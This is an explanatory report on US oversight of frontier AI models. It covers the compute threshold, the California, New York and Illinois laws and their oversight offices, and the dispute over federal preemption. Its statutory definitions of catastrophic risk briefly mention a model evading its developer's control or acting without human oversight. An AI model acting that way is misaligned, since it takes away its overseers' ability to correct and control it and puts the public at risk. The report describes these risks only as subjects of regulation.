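# Oversight agencies for frontier AI models in the United States, and the dispute over state or federal regulation

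## What is being regulated, and who in the United States can regulate it

American lawmakers have argued since 2023 over whether a public body should oversee the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, and whether the states or the federal government should set the rules. California and New York have enacted laws on these models, and the Illinois legislature has passed one. Congress has considered several bills but passed none. Presidents Biden and Trump have both issued executive orders on the subject, with largely opposite aims. Any of these rules would directly bind very few firms, because only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have the money and hardware to build such models.

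### Frontier models and the compute threshold

Most of the bills call these systems frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and New York later adopted the main terms of its definition. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on a broad data set, whose output is general, and that people can adapt to many different tasks. This includes the model behind a general chatbot but not a program that only reads X-rays.

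That number is the compute threshold. Training means repeatedly running data through a model and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. An operation is one step of arithmetic in training, such as a multiplication. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, however fast they are performed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, while 100,000 such chips, running perfectly, would take under twelve days. SB 53 also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and other modifications, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

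Legislators care about what a model can do, but they use a count of operations as a stand-in because a company needs to know in advance whether a law applies. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year. Under the law, a good definition is simple, lets a developer tell before training starts whether the law will cover it, and lets outsiders check the answer. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied early, since a company plans and pays for its chips long before it has a model to test.

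It is harder for outsiders to check how much computation went into a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by a Washington think tank, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Mythos was not among them, although its reported skill at finding software flaws had led the White House that spring to consider government reviews before release. Its absence probably has more to do with what companies disclose than with its size.

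The 10^26 figure comes from Biden's executive order of October 2023, and most state bills copied it. Many bills add a test of company size to spare small firms. SB 53 puts its heavier duties only on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, ties coverage to how much a developer invests in AI research and development, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

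As the frontier advances, models just above a fixed compute threshold may prove harmless, while more efficient methods may give frontier abilities to models well below it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in September 2024, one reason he gave was that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous." The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this concern by setting its upper threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and letting the European AI Office designate smaller models directly. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature must then pass.

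### Catastrophic risk

Laws on frontier models do not cover most complaints about AI. Other statutes deal with problems such as faked sexual images and deceptive political advertising. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 AI laws, most of them narrow, according to a count cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

The frontier laws deal with catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

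- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or, again without oversight, do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from a model repeating publicly available information, and it does not count a fall in a company's share value as damage. An autonomous cyberattack that injured nobody and did $900 million of damage would fall below the statute's threshold.

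Every American bill in CSIS's comparison covers weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks. SB 53 was the first to cover loss of control, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts then added it to their own bills. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

### Statutes and executive orders

A rule for frontier developers can come from a state legislature, from Congress or from the president.

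States have the police power, a general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that the federal government has no such general power. A state legislature can therefore put duties on AI developers, fine them or set up an office to oversee them without a special grant of authority, though the federal Constitution limits how much it may burden commerce with other states. State law cannot override federal law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A state legislature can repeal its own statute, a court can strike it down, and Congress can override it.

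An act of Congress applies across the country, and it can create an agency, fund it and set aside state laws. Congress must base the act on a power listed in the Constitution, usually the power over interstate commerce. Both houses must pass the bill, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and are preparing AI bills, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), but President Trump remains in office and could veto them in 2027. Once an act is in force, only a later act or a court can undo it.

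An executive order is a president's written directive, normally to federal agencies. It needs no vote, but its power is limited. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A president can therefore tell an agency how to use its existing authority, but cannot give it authority that Congress has withheld. Courts can review an order, often through a suit against the officials who carry it out, and any later president can revoke it. Congress can nullify an order that rests on delegated power. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* points out that Congress cannot nullify an order that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the president alone.

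Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws shows the difference between an order and a statute. The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that the order does not itself repeal or invalidate any state law. The order directs federal agencies to take steps that might, such as suing states.

### Where an agency gets its powers

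A federal agency can do only what a statute allows. The Supreme Court has held that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power, as quoted in Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017). Under Trump's order, a national reporting standard would come from the Federal Communications Commission, but Sehgal (2026), in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation to Vermont legislators, observed that Congress has never clearly given the commission authority over AI development.

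An oversight agency needs money and staff as well as legal authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the federal government by agreement with their developers. Its budget is $15 million a year. A House draft bill of June 2026 would have raised that to $100 million and let the center pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale permits, according to a Q&A sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the center's standards would still have been voluntary.

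That power takes two main forms, rulemaking and enforcement. Rulemaking lets an agency add binding detail to a general statute, usually after publishing a proposal and taking comments. This matters for AI because an agency can amend a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a law. According to the committee analysis in the California Assembly's *SB 1047*, the bill would have let its proposed Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027. No office has that power under SB 53. Enforcement means making companies comply, through fines, lawsuits, licences or direct orders.

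Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports from frontier AI developers but cannot tell them to change a model, delay its release or withdraw it. Developers must tell the office within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Large developers must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. The office reviews the incident reports, may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal authorities, and must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. If a large developer breaks SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

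A full regulator might read the same reports, but it could also act on them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, licenses reactors. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would let the federal government keep an unsafe AI model off the market. Some proposals would create an emergency power instead of requiring approval for every release. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, a House bill still in outline, promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

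### Preemption, floors, ceilings and moratoriums

A developer may face a state law and a federal law on the same subject. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail, and lawyers call this displacement of state law preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can also infer that Congress intended to, either because federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate, as with nuclear safety, or because the state law conflicts with the federal one. Two laws conflict when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

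The House draft of June 2026 is an example of express preemption. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A state could therefore still have regulated how people use a finished model.

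A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe their proposal as a floor and say that states could adopt stronger protections. A federal ceiling is a limit that states may not exceed. Fu and Phillips-Robins give the example of nutrition labels on food, where Congress let states enforce the federal rules but not change them. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its own 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling. Congress can also combine the two, as it did in 1967 when it overrode state rules on car pollution but allowed California, which had acted early, to seek a waiver.

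A moratorium bars states from regulating for a set period, whether or not federal rules replace theirs. In 2025 the House added a clause to a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. Hung (2026) stresses that the clause would have covered every such law, not just those that conflicted with federal law. The Senate removed the clause by a vote of 99 to 1 (Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*).

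The clause was unusual. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress stopped states from making their own rules for earlier technologies, from aviation to genetically modified food, it typically supplied a federal rule. They add that the Supreme Court does not allow Congress to forbid states to legislate in a field unless Congress also sets up a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. On that reading, a moratorium without such a scheme could be challenged in court.

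### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- July 2025: The Senate rejects the ten-year moratorium.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws; Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
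- March 2026: The White House publishes its recommendations for a federal AI law.
- June 2026: The White House issues an order on voluntary access to models before release.
- July 2026: House members introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress; House members publish the SAFE AI Act outline.

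## California's proposed Frontier Model Division and Board of Frontier Models

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the first detailed US proposal for a public body devoted to frontier models. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill that February. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, all advocacy groups, sponsored it. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to Tech Policy Press, and both houses passed the final text at the end of August. By then legislators had rewritten the oversight body twice, turning an office that read companies' safety reports and charged them fees into a board that approved regulations but received no reports and had no dedicated funding.

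### The case for a public body

Supporters began their argument with promises that AI companies had already made. In July 2023 seven firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts. The bill's duties were similar, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis from April. But a company can drop a voluntary promise, and outsiders had no right to check whether companies were keeping theirs. In an open letter in June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight."

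Wiener argued that developers needed to test models because they could not otherwise know whether a much larger model would be able to help someone make a weapon. A model's average performance rises predictably with the computation used to train it, he said, but its skill at any one task is less predictable. Training the largest models of early 2024 took about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, so the bill's duties would have fallen mainly on models that did not yet exist.

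In 2024 there was no agreement on what made a good test for such abilities, and Wiener said it was too early to write every guideline into law. The best argument for having an office as well as a statute is that technical staff could publish testing standards and revise them as the field learned more, without a new bill each time. Wiener also doubted that Congress and the White House would act together, and thought California was the natural place to begin because most of the industry had grown up there.

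Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill. Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth." In the statements the committee quoted, they discussed testing and precautions but not the proposed office.

### How the design changed

| | February 2024 | July 2024 | August 2024 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Frontier Model Division | Division under a Board of Frontier Models | Board only |
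| Location | Department of Technology | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Board members | No board | Five | Nine |
| Funding | Fees on developers | Fees on developers | No fees or dedicated fund |
| Who could change the compute thresholds | Nobody | The Division, from 2027 | The Agency with the Board's approval, from 2027 |
| Who received developers' reports | The Division | The Division | The Attorney General |
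| Yearly outside audits | Optional | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it in February, put the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, which manages the state government's own computer systems. This version did not specify who would lead the Division, how many people it would employ or when its first guidance was due.

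Before training a covered model, a developer would have to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability," such as the ability to help make a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could, it would certify this to the Division under penalty of perjury and be exempt from most other duties. If it could not, it would have to adopt safeguards, send the Division its safety plan and certify its compliance every year. The Division would review these yearly certifications, publish a summary of its findings and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also publish anonymised incident reports, accredit private auditors and advise on when an AI incident might justify a state of emergency.

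The Division's strongest power was issuing guidance. Government guidance is usually advisory, but the bill required developers that could not rule out hazardous capabilities to "implement all covered guidance," which included the Division's. The Senate committee expected most developers to be in that position before training. The Division could therefore have added duties without formal rulemaking, though it could not fine a developer or block a release.

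Developers would have funded the Division through fees, which could not exceed the reasonable cost of running it. The money would have gone into a special fund that the Division could spend only when the Legislature appropriated it.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations against SB 1047, said that certifying a model for an exemption required developers to judge its abilities before training it, when they could learn those abilities only by training it. The Senate committee replied that a developer had only to determine whether it could give the required assurance, and could train the model with safeguards if it could not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June anyway. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that it made little sense to treat models above a threshold as risky and then fully exempt some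 of them.

The same committee made outside audits mandatory and let the Division accredit the auditors and change the compute thresholds. Because the Division would now decide which companies the law covered and how strictly it applied, the committee added a Board to oversee it and provide accountability and a range of views. The governor would appoint three of the five members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one. The governor could also appoint an executive officer to run the Board.

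The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) kept the Board but dropped accreditation. The Division would only publish guidance on conducting audits. Developers now had to "consider" its guidance rather than implement it. The Division therefore had less influence over what developers did, although it had more say in which developers the law covered.

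In August Wiener accepted amendments that removed the Division but kept the Board, and that replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. His office said the state could do without a separate regulator because the Attorney General had always been responsible for enforcement. That was true of lawsuits, which the Division could never bring, but the Division was also supposed to read developers' reports and advise the Attorney General on them, and the amendments did not give that job to anyone else. They partly compensated by requiring developers to publish redacted copies of their safety plans and audit reports.

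The final text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). From January 2026 the governor would have appointed five of the Board's nine members, with Senate confirmation:

- a member of the open-source community;
- a member of the AI industry;
- an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- an expert in AI safety;
- an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

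The Speaker would have chosen two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of any background. Members could not take instructions from anyone or hold a financial interest in a company the Board regulated. They could serve at most eight years in a row, but whoever appointed them could remove them at any time, which would have weakened their independence in practice.

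The Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, took over the rulemaking. It had to update the compute thresholds, issue binding rules for audits and publish safety guidance by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. None of these would take effect until the Board approved them, but the text gave the Board no power to write rules itself.

### One model under the final text

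A model trained in early 2026 with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $150 million, would have been covered because it exceeded both thresholds, which were 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. The same model would have been exempt if it had cost $90 million.

The bill required the company to have reasonable protection against hackers, the ability to shut the model down and a written safety plan before training began. The plan had to say how the company would test for critical harms. The bill defined these as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, and harms of similar gravity. The company had to put senior staff in charge of the plan, publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request. If the company rented chips from a computing cluster, the cluster's owner had to record the company's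 identity and what the computing was for.

Before releasing the model, the company had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. The company made that judgment itself, without needing an official's approval. Within 30 days of release, a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the Attorney General, and the company had to file another every year.

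The company would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The Agency's binding audit rules were not due until January 2027, so the first auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow.

Suppose thieves stole the model's weights that November, and the theft clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. The company would have had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of the theft or having good reason to believe it had happened. The Attorney General could then have sued, for instance because the company's security had been unreasonably weak. The court would have considered how good the safety plan was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of similar developers.

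The maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $15 million and $45 million for a model whose computation cost $150 million. Civil penalties applied only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and a court order. A late report alone might have led to a court order but probably not to a fine.

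The Board would have had influence only later, when it voted on the audit rules and on the threshold for the next year's models. It would not have seen the safety plan, the audit or the incident report, and could not have ordered the company to do anything.

### Objections to the design

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported SB 1047 but warned that the AI industry could gain control of the Division. The first draft placed the Division within the Department of Technology. It also required the department to build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and let it accept private donations for the project. The institute expected much of that money to come from the companies that the Division would oversee. The final text made the Board independent of the department and allowed only the University of California to receive donations, if it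 hosted the cluster.

The Board's industry seat carried a similar risk. The ban on financial interests would have kept out anyone with shares in a covered developer, and one member in nine could not have controlled a vote. But the bill did not limit where members could work after they left, so a member might have hoped for a job with a company subject to the rules the Board was approving.

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition wanted California to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to finish its standards. Legislators partly accommodated this by requiring the Agency's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with federal guidance. They did less to address the shortage of skilled staff. The Senate committee had said in April that the state should build up the Division's resources, but legislators removed both the Division and its fees from the final text.

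A California Legislature analysis of a 2025 bill suggests what that expertise would have cost. It reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need 28 staff and $7 million a year to build up its own knowledge of AI. The final text of SB 1047 would have required the Agency to write technical rules every year without dedicated funding, so the objection is stronger against that text than against the first version.

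The coalition complained that developers could not tell which "industry best practices" they had to follow. The Senate committee agreed that the wording was "arguably overly vague," and later drafts weakened the duty. The law firm Orrick (2024) warned in July that yearly changes to the definition of a covered model might extend the bill to more companies.

The Assembly committee considered this power narrow. The regulator had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and only the Legislature could change the $100 million cost test. That protected smaller companies that trained their own models, but not those that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, because the July draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The final text added a minimum of $10 million, but it also loosened the standard from models that pose "the greatest risk" to those that pose "significant risk."

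SB 1047 regulated models by size, and the Chamber of Commerce argued that the state should regulate dangerous uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Regulating use is sensible for many technologies, but it would do little to prevent the harms SB 1047 targeted. Someone who builds a biological weapon is already breaking the law, and another rule on AI use would not stop them. The bill was meant to find dangerous abilities in models before such a person could use them.

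The coalition also argued that a small model may be more dangerous than a large one, which is harder to answer. Wiener's reasoning shows why developers should test very large models, but it does not show that smaller ones are safe. The Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the cost test would still have exempted cheap models.

Developers of open models let anyone download and modify the weights. They feared that the bill's shutdown requirement would force them to build a kill switch into every copy, and that they would be liable for what other people did with their models. The June amendments addressed the first fear by limiting the requirement to models under the developer's control.

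The second fear had more substance. The bill banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that a modified copy would cause a critical harm, and the original developer stayed responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range of fine-tuning. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and noted that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 could start to change a model's behaviour. A company can correct such a mistake in a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published. The bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee of safety, but this duty would still have weighed more heavily on open developers than on closed ones.

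Opponents also predicted economic harm. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) reported a forecast by the consultancy Encina Advisors that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state. Wiener replied that the bill applied only to a handful of developers and put no new duties on the vast majority of startups. The forecast could have come true only if the damage spread indirectly, for example through a shortage of open models for startups to build on.

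### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. But he objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities," and said that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. His veto message also included the complaint about smaller, specialised models.

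These reasons concern the models the bill covered and the evidence for the duties it imposed. None of them is an objection to creating a Board, to its membership, or to its place in state government.

Newsom's point about keeping pace bears on the Board's powers, because the bill was to adapt mainly through a yearly update to its thresholds. That update covered only the amount of computation. If researchers had found a dangerous biology model that cost $20 million to train, neither the Agency nor the Board could have brought it under the law. A regulator with broader powers would have better addressed Newsom's point, but it would also have strengthened the complaint about vague powers.

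Newsom's later actions suggest that the size test was not decisive in his veto. After the veto, he convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report formed the basis of SB 53, and he signed that law although it also relies on a compute threshold. The main difference from SB 1047 is that SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety practices but does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. SB 53 also has no Board, so his signature does not establish whether he objected more to the Board or to the stricter duties, but his stated reasons suggest it was the duties.

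### A stronger version in 2026

A proposed ballot measure revived the idea of a dedicated California regulator. Alexander Oldham filed it on 1 December 2025, according to Ballotpedia (2025). It would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven expert members and far more power than either the Division or the Board.

According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which estimates the cost of ballot measures for the state, frontier companies would have had to register with the commission and obtain a yearly certificate for their plans to protect the public. The commission could have delayed some expansions of a model's abilities, carried out audits and issued emergency orders. It could have fined a company up to 20 percent of its revenue from California, and executives who wilfully broke certain rules would have faced two to six years in prison.

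The measure also addressed funding, which SB 1047's final text had left unresolved. The office estimated the cost at tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would have covered it through registration fees, penalties and a yearly charge, generally of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue.

The California Secretary of State (2026) cleared the measure for signature gathering on 4 February 2026, but it did not reach the November ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. The average initiative campaign in California cost nearly $8.5 million in 2024, so a measure can fail to qualify for lack of money even if voters support it.

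## State offices created with narrower powers

After Newsom's veto, the states that regulated frontier models passed more modest laws, which require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and assign oversight to an existing department instead of a separate regulator. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. None of these laws lets a state official test a model or block its release on safety grounds.

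### Why disclosure came first

The approach owes much to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom's group of experts published in June 2025. The next month, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations. His office described the report's approach as "trust, but verify" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Under SB 53, companies still write their own safety plans, but large companies must publish theirs, and the state can fine them for violating the plans or misleading the public about them.

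The California Legislature gave its reasons in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which endorse the group's principles. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but some provided too little information or provided it inconsistently. A legal duty to publish would hold every large developer to a practice the industry considered sound. It would also cost companies less than SB 1047's duties, since most were already doing much of the work.

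The findings also point to a lack of public information. Companies study the effects of their own models, and outsiders see only what the companies release. Published assessments and incident reports would show lawmakers what the models can do and how they fail. This approach partly answers Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, because the state would gather evidence first and could add stricter duties later. Legislators wrote that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

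An existing emergency office also already takes urgent reports and passes them to other authorities, so the state does not have to appoint a board or set up a new agency. This arrangement works best if the office mainly receives and forwards information. Judging whether a company's risk assessment is sound takes technical staff, whichever department employs them.

In a signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework." Hochul wanted to narrow New York's bill because it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." Illinois governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass a similar law but that many of them were "captive to special interests," the Daily Herald reported.

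### California's SB 53

An earlier version of SB 53, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have given the state more power. It would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model, and required yearly outside audits from 2030. By September 2025 legislators had dropped the audits, sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead, and kept the power to change the definitions for themselves. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reported that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

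The law's main duty falls on large frontier developers, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain, among other things:

- how the company decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- what safeguards it then applies;
- how it uses outside evaluators;
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- how it manages risks from using its models internally.

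SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover these topics but lets the company decide what to say about them. A company must explain how it sets its danger thresholds, for example, but it can set them wherever it likes. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Breaking a framework that is in force violates the law, so a company takes on more legal risk by making detailed promises than by making vague ones.

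A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The report can come out on the same day as the model, so the law does not guarantee the public time to react before the release. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the cuts and keep the full text for five years.

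Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. Large developers send their summaries of internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The incident reports and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

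The office's power to write regulations is very narrow. It can recognise a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, and a developer may then follow the federal rule instead.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies concerned, at 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and far less for the biggest ones. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish transparency reports, but the law sets no civil penalty if they fail to.

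The state depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it, so SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and update them monthly on the resulting investigation.

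### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature also began with a stronger bill. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a version that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted summary of the audit, and let the state's homeland security division and the Attorney General see their full safety protocols.

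Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they brought the act much closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The audit requirement was dropped, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes to months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

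The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article in full and postponed the start date from 90 days after the act became law to 1 January 2027. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office reports to the department's superintendent.

This office can do more than its Californian counterpart because it can adopt regulations to implement the act. It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could, for example, require companies to send it their safety frameworks or to provide more information after an incident. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes some provisions as a "marked departure" from SB 53, despite the act's alignment with California. But the rulemaking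 power mainly covers information, and the act does not authorise the office to decide which models are safe enough to release.

New York also registers companies. From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's main owners and its contacts for officials, and the company must renew it every two years. Registration resembles a licence, but the office checks the company's identity and payment, not what its model can do. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. Larger fines require a lawsuit by the Attorney General.

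The fees give the office dedicated income, which SB 1047's Board would have lacked. New York's Department of Financial Services divides the full cost of administering the act among the large developers. A few companies will therefore pay for the office that oversees them, but they cannot individually negotiate what they pay because the department sets the amounts.

From 1 January 2028, the office must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, other information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, and any changes it recommends to the act. The amended act has no whistleblower section like California's.

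### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require yearly audits by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The NYU Stern center reported that technology lobbyists fiercely opposed the bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

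Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the work to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Developers must send incident reports to the agency and the Attorney General, and both must review them. As in New York, large developers must register and share the cost of administration, but Illinois requires them to renew their registration every year. The agency has no general power to write rules. It must publish its first yearly report by 1 January 2029.

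The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer can require the auditor to read documents on site or take no copies.

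The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has departed from the requirements, and how strong its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General, so the state does not automatically see the redacted parts.

The audit covers compliance, which is narrower than safety. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a certain level. The auditor can check whether the company ran the tests and followed its own rule. The company could pass the audit even if it set the level too high. Illinois also lets the company choose its auditor, within these limits, and does not license auditors.

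### The three laws compared

All three enacted laws define a frontier model and a large frontier developer in the same way, and they list the same critical safety incidents. They differ mainly in how quickly developers must report and in what the office receiving the reports can do.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
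| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
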